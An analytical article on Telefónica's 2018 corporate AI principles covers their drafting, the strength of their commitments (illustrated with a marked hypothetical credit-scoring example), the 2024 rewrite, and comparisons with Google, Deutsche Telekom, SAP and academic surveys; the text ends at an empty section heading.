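# Telefónica's 2018 AI principles: content, origins and reception

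## Where did Telefónica's AI principles come from, and who wrote them?

Telefónica's AI principles are a public statement of the values that the Spanish telecommunications company commits to following when it designs, develops or uses artificial intelligence (AI). The company's Executive Committee approved them in October 2018, and Telefónica released them on the 30th. They are a few pages long, with five headings: fair AI, transparent and explainable AI, human-centric AI, privacy and security by design, and working with partners and third parties. Telefónica replaced them with a rewritten text in June 2024.

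Corporate AI principles are voluntary public statements of how a company intends to behave when it builds, buys or uses AI.

### The company and its uses of AI

Three Telefónica employees wrote *Responsible AI by Design in Practice* (Benjamins, Barbado and Sierra, 2019), which gave the company's size as 24 countries, 127,000 employees, 52 billion euros in revenue and 343 million "accesses" (lines and subscriptions). One of them, Richard Benjamins, was then Telefónica's Data and AI Ambassador. In Huawei's April 2019 podcast interview *Telefónica Builds a Better World With Ethical AI*, he sorted the company's uses of AI into three areas.

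Telefónica uses AI internally to predict which customers are about to leave, plan where to build out its mobile network, and manage the fleet of cars that takes installers to people's homes. Customers can also ask AI systems, such as the company's virtual assistant, Aura, about their own accounts. Finally, Telefónica sells insights to businesses and governments based on the data that phones generate on its network, such as how many people pass a shop or how a city's commuters move. It offers similar analyses at a special rate to bodies such as the United Nations, which use them after earthquakes and floods or to forecast the spread of disease.

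In a later document on its responsible use of AI, Telefónica counted this humanitarian work as a fourth area and said that both it and the work for business customers always use anonymised and aggregated data. That is hard to reconcile with LUCA Scoring, a product the company advertised in 2018. Telefónica's data business, LUCA, used mobile data to produce credit scores for people in Latin America with little or no banking history, and a credit score has to be about a particular person. Perhaps the practice had changed by the time of the later document. Even so, because it had helped decide who got loans, Telefónica had a direct interest in the two technical problems at the centre of its principles.

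The first is algorithmic bias, which occurs when an AI system's results put one group of people at an unfair disadvantage, often because the system learned from data that already contained that disadvantage. Deleting the sensitive detail from the data may not help. Benjamins and colleagues pointed to "proxy" variables, which correlate with the deleted detail, so that a postal code can stand in for ethnicity. The second is explainability, the degree to which people can understand how a system reached a result. Anyone can follow the steps of a simple decision tree, but not those of a large neural network, even though the more complex model may be more accurate.

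### What worried the company in 2018

Telefónica explained its motives in two blog posts with the same main title. In the first, *From AI Principles to Responsible AI* (last weeks of 2018), the company wrote that several firms had published principles in response to the risks of AI. The post's footnotes cite three cases. The news site ProPublica had reported bias in the scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool that the BBC's headline called "sexist AI". *New Scientist* had warned that mass face recognition by American police would sweep up innocent people.

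The second post, *From AI Principles to Responsible AI*, is by Benjamins alone. It returns to the subject of police and face recognition, this time discussing Amazon's commercial product, Rekognition. Benjamins objected to public services depending on a "black box" when nobody outside the vendor has information about its bias and performance. Benjamins also cited the April 2018 protest at Google, in which employees wrote to their chief executive opposing the company's work for the Pentagon and, by Benjamins's account, made Google reconsider.

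Both posts came out after the principles, so they show how Telefónica justified the text but not necessarily what material its drafters worked from. One small clue to earlier work is that most of the footnotes in Benjamins's post carry a second date, May 2018, which looks like the month when someone consulted the sources. If so, Benjamins or a colleague was collecting material on AI ethics about five months before the principles came out.

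Telefónica took its definition of AI from the European Commission's communication on AI for Europe, which the Council of the European Union dates to 25 April 2018. A footnote in *AI Principles of Telefonica* (2018) reproduces the Commission's wording, which defines AI as systems that analyse their environment and act on it, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. The definition covers pure software, such as voice assistants and search engines, as well as robots, cars and drones, so it includes most of what Telefónica was doing with customer data. The company could not have borrowed much more from the Commission, whose ethics guidelines for AI did not appear until six months after the principles.

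### The Manifesto for a New Digital Deal

Telefónica presented the principles as an extension of its existing commitments. In the introduction it cited its Business Principles, the code of conduct for the whole group, and its Human Rights Policy. A more direct source is Telefónica's *A Manifesto for a New Digital Deal*, a much longer document from June 2018, which Benjamins called the "starting point" for the AI principles. Telefónica Deutschland, the company's German subsidiary, drew the same connection when it presented the Manifesto in Berlin the following spring. Its *Digital manifesto presented in Berlin* (2019) listed ethical principles for AI among the practical steps the company was taking.

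The Manifesto is a policy paper of nearly a hundred pages, addressed mainly to governments, and AI is only one of its subjects. Telefónica (2018) announced it in a press release on 25 June as an entirely renewed version of the 2014 first edition. The "deal" in its title is a new social contract for the digital age between governments, business and civil society. Its conclusions fall under five headings: inclusiveness, transparency and choice, accountability, responsibility, and fairness and non-discrimination.

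It is also a lobbying document. Telefónica wanted the big internet platforms to pay more tax where their users live and to obey the same rules as telecommunications operators. It also wanted regulators to relax some net neutrality rules, which require networks to treat all traffic alike. The document discusses AI largely as part of this lobbying, in a chapter on "fairer platforms and accountable algorithms", and the press release called for the ethical use of AI "especially by these large platforms". Telefónica had directed much of this advice at its rivals, but four months later it adopted AI principles of its own.

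Much of the principles' content already appears in the Manifesto, sometimes in more concrete form. Telefónica asked there how a company could keep a machine-learning recruitment system from discriminating by race or gender when a candidate's school or home address may reveal both, and how anyone could be sure that training data would not reproduce real-life unfairness. The fairness clause in the October principles addresses the same concern about training data. The Manifesto also called for openness about what data a company collects, when it collects them and how it uses them, and the principles apply this idea to the data in AI systems. The Manifesto's chapter on trust in data includes privacy by design and security by design, which mean building protection into a product from the start. The Manifesto discusses fake news for several pages, while the principles cover it in a phrase in the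 human-centric clause. The term "human-centric" comes from the Manifesto's subtitle, *Towards a human-centric digitalisation*.

Telefónica's Manifesto suggested that, as a first step, "key players" could define principles of responsible innovation for AI among themselves. In October, Telefónica took the narrower step of writing principles for itself.

Telefónica left other earlier ideas out of the principles. In the Manifesto, it had recommended that businesses set up internal committees on AI ethics, citing Microsoft's as one model. The principles don't provide for one, and in a blog post in late 2018 Telefónica argued against control by committee, at least for now, because it would slow down a field in which speed mattered. At the Manifesto's presentation, the company's general secretary, Pablo de Carvajal, went further than the written text and demanded that AI and algorithms be auditable,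 according to *A Digital Manifesto for a human-centric digitalisation*. The October principles contain no promise to let anyone audit Telefónica's own systems, only a right for Telefónica to check what its suppliers declare about theirs.

The principles also leave out large social questions: jobs, legal liability, autonomous weapons and the concentration of data in a few companies. The reason Benjamins and colleagues gave was that liability, malicious use, warfare and AI's effect on jobs are beyond what a private organisation can act on and belong to governments.

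*Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (Benjamins, 2020) later turned this reasoning into a procedure for other organisations. It advises them first to set aside issues that only governments can settle. Among the remaining issues, they should concentrate on unintended harms, such as accidental bias, because they already control how they choose to use AI. Then they should decide whether to cover everything that matters in an AI system or only what is specific to AI. Telefónica's list fits this procedure well. For instance, it has no principle on safety because, according to the 2019 paper, safety matters a great deal in running mobile antennas but is not specific to AI. However, Benjamins published the procedure fifteen months after the principles and offered it as advice, so it may make the 2018 process look more orderly than it was.

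### Approval and release

The title page of the principles is dated October 2018 and marked "Approved by Executive Committee". In a press release of 30 October, Telefónica (2018) confirmed the approval, said the principles apply in all the group's markets, and called itself one of the first companies in the world with such guidelines. It also said it would assess its AI projects against the principles from then on.

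Telefónica was not quite consistent about what to call the principles. The press release refers to "AI principles and ethical guidelines", but six months later Benjamins told Huawei's interviewer that the company did not call them ethical guidelines, "because that is too broad for an organization".

José María Álvarez-Pallete, the chairman and chief executive, was the public face of both documents. He signed the Manifesto's foreword, and the October press release quotes him as worried about fake news, addiction to technology and social bias in algorithms. The quotation repeats a sentence from the principles nearly word for word, so it is poor evidence of what he personally contributed. However, it ends with a promise to do everything in the company's power, with others, to "eradicate" these tendencies, whereas the principles commit Telefónica to work against them as far as they are within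 its control.

### The evidence on authorship

No author's name appears on the principles, and no public list of drafters is known. The Manifesto, however, credits eight authors on its last page, including Gonzalo López-Barajas. Its contact address is the public policy team's, and the public relations firm Hill+Knowlton Strategies provided consultancy and design. Benjamins is one of about seventy people the company thanks in the acknowledgements.

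The most direct statement about the drafting is a sentence from 2020, in which Benjamins wrote that the principles came out of "a multi-departmental initiative" that drew on existing literature and on considerations particular to the sector. Which departments took part remains unclear. Two documents list the departments involved in designing Responsible AI by Design, the internal method for applying the principles. The 2019 paper by Benjamins and colleagues lists Engineering, Security, Legal, Business, IT, Human Resources and Procurement, and the company's later document gives a similar list that adds Corporate Ethics & Sustainability and leaves out IT. Some of these departments may well have worked on the principles too, but the lists do not establish that.

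One person, Gonzalo López-Barajas Húder, has a documented part in the work. He is a telecommunications engineer and head of public policy and internet at Telefónica. According to his biography on the OECD's AI policy site, *Gonzalo López-Barajas Húder*, he was "engaged in the development" of AI-related issues in the Manifesto and the AI principles, and in the company's part in the EU and OECD consultations on AI. People usually supply such biographies themselves, and "engaged in" could mean anything from writing the first draft to commenting on the last. But the claim is specific, and he is also named as an author of the Manifesto, which makes it more credible.

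The evidence that Benjamins wrote the principles is mostly circumstantial. He holds a doctorate in cognitive science, had spent ten years at Telefónica, had been chief data officer of the insurer AXA for a time, and knew the technical literature. He explained the principles in public more than anyone else, led the 2019 paper, and said in the Huawei interview that "we defined some principles of AI". But employees who speak for a company routinely say "we", and at the end of the same interview he said the work he had been discussing was done by many people across the company "and even outside the company". He did not explain who the outsiders were.

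Richard Benjamins's biographies don't credit him with writing the principles, though that would have been an obvious achievement to include. Telefónica's *Richard Benjamins* describes him as the founder of its "AI for Society and Environment" area, which includes the ethical use of AI. *Speaker Bio*, from the mobile industry trade fair MWC Barcelona, credits him with a "pivotal role" in shaping the company's approach to AI ethics. That role could include work on the 2018 text, or only the training and internal review that followed.

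I think joint authorship by the public policy team and the data specialists fits the record better than a single author, with López-Barajas the one confirmed participant and Benjamins a probable one. If Benjamins has given a first-hand account, it is most likely in his book *A Data-Driven Company*, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Richard Benjamins* dates to 2021, or in his 2024 podcast conversation with Kevin Werbach of the Wharton business school. The published summary of that episode, The Road to Accountable AI's *Richard Benjamins* (2024), covers ethics committees, generative AI and the EU's AI Act, but not who drafted the principles. The short description of another interview, in the *Responsible AI Expert Series* (2025) from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, mentions a discussion of principles versus practice but not the drafting.

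## What does the 2018 text commit the company to?

The verbs in Telefónica's 2018 principles commit the company to very different degrees. Telefónica promises a result when it writes "we will ensure", an effort when it writes "we seek", and nothing when it writes "we are concerned". Some clauses mix all three, so only a close reading shows what the company committed to.

Even the introduction differs by language. In English, the principles are those Telefónica "abides" (presumably "abides by") when it designs, develops or uses AI. The Spanish version has *persigue* ("pursues") instead (Telefónica, 2018), which makes the principles sound more like goals than rules. The Spanish is probably a translation, since it renders "training data" as *datos de formación*, which suggests data for training staff. Telefónica did not indicate which version prevails.

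An invented example, unconnected with any real Telefónica product, makes the clauses easier to test. Suppose 10,000 customers ask to pay for a handset in instalments, of whom 9,000 would pay in full and 1,000 would not. Telefónica has bought a model from a vendor to predict who will stop paying, and it refuses everyone the model flags.

### Fair AI

The company promises only to "seek to ensure" fair results. It explains that results should not discriminate by race, ethnic origin, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or "any other personal condition". It makes a firmer commitment on training data, saying it "will apply technology" to make it less likely that the data create or reinforce unfair bias. So it has to use some technical remedy, though it doesn't promise that the remedy will work.

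Telefónica might not have to do even that for a model it buys from a vendor, because the promise covers "the training data sets we use". In the example, the vendor trained the model and Telefónica only runs it.

The clause also deals with errors. The handset model produces a false positive when it flags a customer who would have paid every instalment, and a false negative when it passes a customer who then stops paying. Making the model stricter produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

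| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable payers refused (false positives) | 700 | 300 |
| Non-payers accepted (false negatives) | 200 | 600 |
| Total errors among 10,000 applicants | 900 | 900 |

Both settings classify 91% of applicants correctly, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show which is better. Suppose each unpaid handset costs Telefónica €400 and each reliable customer it turns away costs €100 in lost profit. The strict setting then costs €150,000 and the lenient one €270,000. On cost alone, the company would choose the strict setting, which refuses 400 more people who would have paid.

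Telefónica promises to "consider the impact of the algorithm in the specific domain" when it tunes a model for these errors. Tying the balance to the domain makes sense because the harm varies so much. If a model predicts which customers are about to leave, a false positive means someone gets a discount they didn't need, while a false negative in cancer screening can be fatal. But Telefónica promises only to consider the impact, so it could weigh those 400 customers against €120,000 and choose the money without breaking its promise.

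The company also did not adopt a measure of discrimination. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,000 reliable payers belong to an ethnic minority, and the strict model wrongly refuses 350 of them, along with 350 of the other 7,000. The error rate is then 17.5% for the minority and 5% for everyone else, perhaps because postal code acts as a proxy for ethnicity. This closely resembles the discriminatory impact that Telefónica seeks to avoid, but the company set no limit on how large such a gap may be, so an outsider would struggle to show a breach.

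### Transparent and explainable AI

This clause has firmer wording. Telefónica "will be explicit" about the kinds of data its AI systems use, personal or not, and about their purpose. It will also tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Telefónica would therefore have to tell a customer who applied for the handset through a virtual assistant that the assistant was an AI system. If a shop employee read the model's answer off a screen instead, the customer would arguably not be interacting directly with AI, and Telefónica would not have to disclose its use.

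Telefónica set two levels of explainability for decisions. Whenever AI takes or supports a decision, the company commits to taking the measures needed to guarantee an understanding "adequate to the application area", which may be very little for a system that balances network traffic. If the decisions "significantly affect people's lives", the company "will ensure" that it understands the logic behind them.

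The stricter duty also covers third-party technology, so a vendor's trade secrets would not excuse Telefónica. If the vendor refused to explain how the handset model works, Telefónica would have to work out its logic some other way or stop using the model.

That is probably the most demanding promise in the document, but Telefónica decides which effects are significant. Being refused a phone on credit may be trivial for one customer and serious for another who needs the phone to find work. Telefónica also promises to understand why the model refused someone, but not to tell that person. It went further in its later account of how it applies the principles, writing that explanations should suit the user's profile.

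### Human-centric AI

The human-centric clause sounds the most ambitious but commits the company to the least. Under it, AI "should" serve society, and AI systems "should always stay under human control". Telefónica is "conscious" that its use of AI should in no way harm human rights or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The clause's only commitment is that Telefónica will work, where it has control, against fake news, technology addiction and social bias, which it is "concerned" about.

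The company did not define human control. At the strict setting, the handset model refuses 1,500 people, including the 800 non-payers it correctly flags. Human control might mean that an employee reviews every refusal, or only that a manager can switch the model off. The sentence on human control is also missing from the Spanish version. The translator may have dropped it, or someone may have added it to the English later.

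### Privacy and security by design

The wording here is firm again, but most of it refers to rules Telefónica already had: its privacy policy, its Privacy by Design and Security by Design methods, and each country's laws. The company promises to comply "at all times" with a list of data protection principles, such as data minimisation and storage limitation. The list closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since May 2018.

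The list oddly omits the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, which restricts a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. That would matter if the handset model drew on call records that Telefónica kept for billing. The GDPR binds the company in the EU anyway, so the omission has little legal effect there.

The clause's one addition is to extend the principles to anonymised and aggregated data, which data protection law mostly does not cover. Telefónica sells insights drawn from this data.

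Telefónica has been open about relying on existing rules. It wrote in the later account that privacy and security matter for any digital system, so its internal questionnaire on AI projects refers staff to the data protection officer and the chief information security officer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that Benjamins co-wrote, also recommends building new procedures for what is specific to AI and using existing ones for the rest.

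### Working with partners and third parties

The last clause covers AI-based products and services that Telefónica delivers to customers together with partners or third parties. For these, Telefónica reserves a contractual right to verify what suppliers declare about their logic and data.

The clause gives Telefónica the right to check vendors' declarations but does not require it to do so. It also concerns only whether the declarations are true. If the vendor of the handset model declares that the model uses postal codes, the declaration is accurate, and the clause does not address how postal codes affect the minority's error rate. The clause may not even apply, because it is unclear whether a phone bought on credit counts as an "AI-based" product.

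The 2018 principles offer no appeal, human review or remedy to customers whom the model wrongly refused. They also name no person or office as responsible for a bad decision. EU law gives people some rights against fully automated decisions, but Telefónica added none of its own.

### What the publicity promised

Telefónica made stronger promises in its publicity than in its principles. The clearest example is *Our Artificial Intelligence Principles*, an undated infographic in which the company guarantees "that there are no discriminatory elements when AI learns and algorithms decide". In the principles it promised only to make bias less likely. The hypothetical gap between 17.5% and 5% would be hard to reconcile with the guarantee, but whether it broke the principles would be debatable.

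The wording on supplier checks changed in the same way, from a right to a commitment, and then to a statement that the company does check. In the October 2018 press release, Telefónica said it was "committed to verifying the logic and data used by the providers" and that the principles extended throughout the value chain. The infographic reads "We confirm the veracity of the logic and the data". Benjamins wrote in 2020 that the principles apply to providers of AI solutions, although the 2018 text does not require suppliers to follow them.

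Some of this comes from condensing a policy into a few bullet points, which also cut commitments that reflect well on Telefónica. Neither the press release nor the infographic mentions human control, and the infographic omits the stricter duty to understand decisions that significantly affect people. But brevity doesn't explain the supplier line, since "We may check our suppliers" would have been just as short.

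In 2023 Telefónica restated the principles in *Artificial Intelligence*, a public policy paper that recommends self-regulation for lower-risk uses of AI. The paper changes the wording of the guarantee about discrimination to "we ensure" and adds a claim that is not in the 2018 text, that Telefónica requires suppliers to adopt its AI principles or have similar ones. The company's purchasing contracts may have included this requirement by then.

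In the same paper, Telefónica called the principles "internally binding". The 2018 text does not contain the word "binding" or any penalty, but the Executive Committee had approved it, and Telefónica's *Business Principles and Policies* lists the AI principles among the policies "with which all employees must comply". So the phrase seems fair if it means that a manager can hold staff to the principles. The text gives customers and suppliers nothing to enforce, and employees only have to "seek" fair results, not achieve them. In December 2023, Telefónica approved a separate internal regulation on AI governance, which also binds the group's companies and employees.

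### The 2024 text

*Telefonica Artificial Intelligence Principles*, subtitled "AI Code of conduct" and dated 26 June 2024, replaced the 2018 text. It is longer, covers more ground and has six principles instead of five, but it weakens several of the earlier text's firmest promises.

The human-centred principle now comes first. The company used to say that AI systems should "always stay under human control", but now believes that human oversight "appropriate to each AI use case" is crucial. The change is defensible, because a mobile network makes automatic adjustments far faster than anyone could approve them, so "always" was either unrealistic or so loose that it meant little. But Telefónica could now decide that a few spot checks are appropriate for the handset model. The Spanish version never had the sentence on human control, so the oversight is new to its readers. The company also added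 the protection of vulnerable groups and dropped its concerns about fake news and technology addiction.

The change to explainability is harder to defend. "We will ensure we understand the logic" became "We try to comprehend the logic". The new sentence covers all models, but the stricter duty for decisions that significantly affect people's lives is gone. Telefónica also wants a "fair balance between performance and explainability", which gives it a reason to keep an accurate model that it can't explain. Under the old wording, the company would have broken a promise if it had judged the handset refusals significant and then failed to understand them, whereas now it only has to try. The Spanish text in Telefónica (2024) also says *tratamos de entender*, "we try to understand", so the weaker wording isn't a translation error. Telefónica also dropped its promise to be explicit about the kinds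 of data it uses and why.

Telefónica widened its fairness aims to include accessibility and bias that comes from an algorithm's design, not just from its training data. However, it now says it "works on" applying technology against bias, where it previously said it "will apply" such technology. It also replaced the sentence about false positives and false negatives with a statement that it promotes accuracy. Accuracy is little help in choosing between the handset model's two settings, because the model is 91% accurate at either.

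Telefónica kept the firm wording of the privacy and security principle and added more. It included purpose limitation in the list of data protection rules and wrote that it "will also ensure" that its AI systems are robust against attacks and attempts at manipulation. In the new environmental principle, the company mostly commits to making an effort. It works to minimise AI's environmental impact and strives to assess it, in line with its goal of net-zero emissions by 2040.

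The supplier clause became a much broader principle on responsibility and accountability throughout the value chain, covering Telefónica's own systems, third-party components and the AI it sells. But the principle drops the contractual right to verify suppliers' declarations. Instead, Telefónica strives to ensure that systems work correctly and that it can trace decisions. It leaves the assignment of roles to its 2023 governance model, which it says also makes audits easier by supplying evidence, but it does not say who may carry out those audits.

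Telefónica explained the rewrite in a blog post, *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles*. It cited its experience since 2018, the arrival of generative AI, the EU's AI Act and the need to match its new governance model, and said it wanted "above all" to include the environment. These reasons account well for the additions. The company described the result as a strengthened commitment but gave no reason for the softer verbs. It also wrote that it builds trust "by explaining the logic of models", which is again more than the principles promise.

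The 2024 text gave customers a little more by mentioning "consultation channels" for their questions and comments. According to Telefónica's *Consolidated Annual Report 2025* (2026), anyone can send the company queries about its ethical code and related policies, and outsiders can report suspected breaches of internal rules through its whistleblowing channel. According to the same report, customers in Spain and Brazil can also ask a second-level complaints service to review an issue. Someone refused a handset therefore has places to complain, but the AI principles still give them no right to a new decision. In *AI regulation*, a post on the company's own blog, Muñoz Marcos listed "whether an automated decision can be reviewed" among the things users want to know, but the principles don't specify this.

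The 2024 text still appears to be in force in late 2026. The annual report, published in March 2026, includes the "AI Code of conduct" among the company's policies, and Muñoz Marcos described all six principles as current. On 24 November 2026, Telefónica still called itself a pioneer in AI ethics "since 2018" on its code of ethics page, which mentioned no newer AI principles.

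## How do they compare with other corporate principles of 2018?

Telefónica's promises on fairness, transparency, privacy and security were common among the companies that published AI principles around 2018. Its principles differed more in adding a check on suppliers and in omitting safety, accountability and any list of uses the company would refuse.

### "One of the first companies in the world"

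Telefónica used this phrase in the headline of its October 2018 press release, but at least three companies had announced principles earlier. Deutsche Telekom, the German operator and Telefónica's nearest rival on AI principles, announced its guidelines in May 2018, and Google followed on 7 June. DeepMind, Google's AI research subsidiary, had issued principles "long before Google did so", according to *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021).

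On Telefónica's blog in late 2018, Benjamins named IBM, Microsoft, Google and Deutsche Telekom as companies that had published principles. De Laat's list of companies with AI principles also includes SAP, Sony, Tieto and Unity, but he gave no dates, so Telefónica's exact place in the order of publication is uncertain, though it was fourth at best.

That still makes "one of the first" a fair, if loose, description. De Laat found only 19 companies with explicit AI principles by early 2021, not counting Chinese firms or those without substantial AI work of their own. But Telefónica was not among the pioneers, and Deutsche Telekom has also called itself "one of the first Groups worldwide" to adopt such rules. Telefónica could more safely have claimed to be early among telecommunications companies. It and Deutsche Telekom are the only telecommunications companies on de Laat's list, which leaves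 out the Nordic operator Telia because Telia had only just started its AI work.

### Four sets of principles side by side

The table compares Telefónica's 2018 text with those of Google, Deutsche Telekom and SAP, the German business software company. The SAP column and much of the Deutsche Telekom column rely on de Laat's summaries, so "none listed" means he recorded nothing under that heading.

| | Telefónica | Google | Deutsche Telekom | SAP |
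|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Seeks fair results; will use technology against bias in training data | Will seek to avoid unjust impacts on people | Fairness; no biased data | No bias or discrimination; inclusivity |
| Explainability | Will ensure it understands decisions that significantly affect people | "Relevant explanations" | No black boxes | Transparency |
| Safety | None | Safety practices, with testing and monitoring "in appropriate cases" | Robustness | Safety and reliability |
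| Privacy | Existing privacy policy; principles extend to anonymised data | Notice, consent and control over data | Data privacy | Data protection and privacy |
| Accountability | None | Opportunities for feedback and appeal | Clear responsibility for each AI system; auditability | None listed |
| Human control | "Always" | "Appropriate" direction and control | Constant readiness to intervene | None listed |
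| Human rights | No negative impact | No technology whose purpose violates them | None listed | Respect for human rights |
| Suppliers | Right to verify what they declare | None | None listed | None listed |
| Excluded uses | None | Four, including weapons | None listed | None listed |

### Google and the uses it ruled out

Google wrote its principles under pressure from its staff. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees had signed the April 2018 petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and that dozens resigned the following month.

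Google's principles listed seven objectives, followed by four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Kelleher's headline called Google's pledge vague, with some reason. Google could still proceed with a harmful technology if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". It ruled out weapons and other technologies only if their principal purpose or implementation was to injure people, and it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training and recruitment. Unlike Telefónica, however, Google named products it would refuse to build.

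Benjamins and colleagues said they left out warfare because it is a matter for governments. Google's list, which ruled out weapons, is a good counterexample, because any company can decide not to sell weapons even if it can't stop others from doing so. Element AI, a much smaller Canadian firm, also ruled out offensive weapons for the military and police. For a telephone company, a promise about weapons would have required little sacrifice and had little effect. A promise about surveillance would have mattered more, since Telefónica sells insights into where people go.

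Google also set a test for whether to start a project. It would proceed where it believed the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". Telefónica said that AI should benefit people and not harm human rights, but most of its clauses are about how to carry out a project it has already decided on.

Google's principles offered "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". That wording would have given the customer whom the handset model wrongly refused some basis for a complaint, while Telefónica's gives none. But Telefónica, unlike Google, promised to understand its own systems, at least for decisions that significantly affect people's lives, and to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system.

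The supplier clause probably reflects the companies' different positions in the market. Telefónica buys AI and sells products together with partners, so it worried about what vendors told it. Google supplies AI to others, and said it would consider how customers were likely to use a technology and whether it was providing a general tool or a custom system.

Google deleted its list of excluded uses on 4 February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported that a spokesperson responded by sharing a new company blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness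 to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) accused the company of backtracking on its principles.

Telefónica had made a similar change in 2024, when it replaced human control "always" with oversight "appropriate to each AI use case". Google's change was the greater loss, because outsiders can check a ban on weapons much more easily than a promise of appropriate oversight. It also shows how little obliges a company to keep voluntary principles, even specific ones. In 2018 Google called its principles "concrete standards", though it also said it was willing to adapt its approach over time.

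### Deutsche Telekom, SAP and Microsoft

Deutsche Telekom is the most useful comparison because it also runs mobile networks and holds data on millions of customers. Differences between its principles and Telefónica's are therefore hard to attribute to the industry.

The biggest difference is in how they assign responsibility. The first point in Deutsche Telekom's summary of its nine guidelines is a "clear definition of who is responsible for which AI system", whereas Telefónica named nobody. Deutsche Telekom was also more concrete about human control, which it described as being continuously ready to interfere in AI systems to prevent or reduce damage. That would at least require someone who can stop the handset model. Telefónica's "always stay under human control" might require more or less than that.

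Deutsche Telekom also described how it wrote its guidelines, while Telefónica has published nothing comparable about its own drafting. Deutsche Telekom's chief compliance officer, Manuela Mackert, and her team contacted every unit that used AI and contributed to its development, including IT security, data privacy, finance and customer service, and asked them to develop a policy. The company described the result as "binding for us all". *Artificial intelligence is more than a technology*, a later version of the company's summary, lists outside organisations with which it had discussed the subject, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Stanford.

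Telefónica's principles are stronger on human rights and suppliers, neither of which appears in de Laat's summary of Deutsche Telekom's guidelines. Deutsche Telekom did promise to engage with stakeholders and share its know-how.

Like Telefónica, SAP had no accountability principle, but it set up a steering committee of senior leaders and an outside advisory panel on AI ethics. SAP also promised to discuss AI's economic and social impact with wider society. Telefónica left out the effect on jobs because a private company cannot settle that issue, but it could have offered to join the discussion, as SAP did. Telefónica's Manifesto had already covered some of those questions.

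Microsoft's principles had almost the opposite strengths to Telefónica's. They included accountability, safety and reliability, but de Laat recorded no broader commitments in them, such as human rights or human control.

### How two surveys classified the principles

Two academic surveys compare Telefónica's principles with those of other organisations. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) covered 36 documents from governments, companies and other organisations, and sorted their contents into eight themes, including accountability. Telefónica's was one of the private-sector documents.

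De Laat, at the University of Groningen, surveyed only companies with substantial AI work of their own. He drew them from existing inventories of AI principles and found one more through a web search. He then sorted the wording of the companies' own statements into five main principles and a column for everything else. One of his inventories was a Harvard study from the Berkman Klein Center, almost certainly the one by Fjeld and colleagues, who worked there. Telefónica's inclusion in both surveys therefore means little, but de Laat classified the statements himself.

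The surveys agree that Telefónica had no accountability principle. In de Laat's table, 13 of the 19 companies had one, and the six without one were Telefónica, SAP, Sony, Philips, Kakao and the consultancy McKinsey. Telefónica covered the other four main principles, and de Laat found that nearly all the companies covered four or five.

Telefónica looks more distinctive in de Laat's column of broader commitments. It is the only company listed as committing to check its suppliers. Only Telefónica, Google and Element AI promised to keep humans in control, though Philips promised human supervision. Eight of the 19 companies mentioned human rights, and three, including Telefónica, mentioned sustainable development.

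De Laat's headings hide two details. He put safety and security in a single column, where Telefónica's entry reads only "Security", so the company gets credit under a heading that it only half covers. He also noted that Telefónica alone mentioned accuracy, and then deleted it from the table as a normal requirement of any system. That is reasonable for accuracy itself. But Telefónica's sentence was about weighing false positives against false negatives according to the harm they do, which is a question of fairness as much as of accuracy. It was one of the more thoughtful parts of the 2018 text, and the table leaves no trace of it.

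De Laat warned against reading too much into the similarity between companies' principles. "Transparency", for instance, could mean explaining how a system produced a prediction, which factors mattered most, or what would have to change for a different result. Telefónica did not promise the last of these, which would probably be the most useful to a customer who had been refused.

### The European guidelines

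In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published its ethics guidelines, which set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability. Benjamins and colleagues compared Telefónica's principles with this list, found them "broadly in line", and explained why two of the seven requirements had no separate principle.

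They argued against a safety or robustness principle because neither is specific to AI, using mobile antennas as their example, and because the principles only had to suit a telecommunications company.

This is the weaker of their two explanations. Privacy and security aren't specific to AI either, but Telefónica gave them a principle because they play a key role in it. Robustness arguably deserves the same treatment, since AI models can fail in ways that antennas don't. For example, applicants for the handset might learn which answers the model accepts and give them whether or not they were true. Researchers were already studying deliberate attempts to fool AI models, and IBM had an open-source toolbox for defending against them. The argument about the industry adds little support, because Deutsche Telekom also runs antennas and de Laat listed robustness among its principles.

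Telefónica had a better reason for leaving accountability out of its principles. Benjamins and colleagues wrote that the principles were one part of a larger method, Responsible AI by Design, whose governance model dealt with accountability by assigning responsibilities. A company needs an internal procedure to make anyone accountable, and listing accountability as a value isn't enough. SAP may have made a similar choice, judging by its committees.

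But the governance model was still at an early stage. In late 2018 Benjamins listed governance among the things that a complete method "would at least need to include", and favoured a "light form" in which staff would resolve most issues themselves and escalate only the doubtful ones. It was also internal, so an employee might learn from it who had to answer for the handset model, but a customer reading the published principles would not. An internal chain of responsibility doesn't provide the accountability described in the heading of Google's principle, "Be accountable to people".

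Telefónica's 2024 rewrite filled both gaps. It added an accountability principle even though the company had a formal governance model by then, which made such a principle less necessary than before by the reasoning given in 2019.

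## Were the principles applied, and what did outsiders say?

In its October 2018 press release, Telefónica said it would assess its AI projects against the principles from then on. It has since described its assessment process in some detail, but it does not appear to have published how many projects it has assessed or whether it changed any as a result.

### The launch coverage

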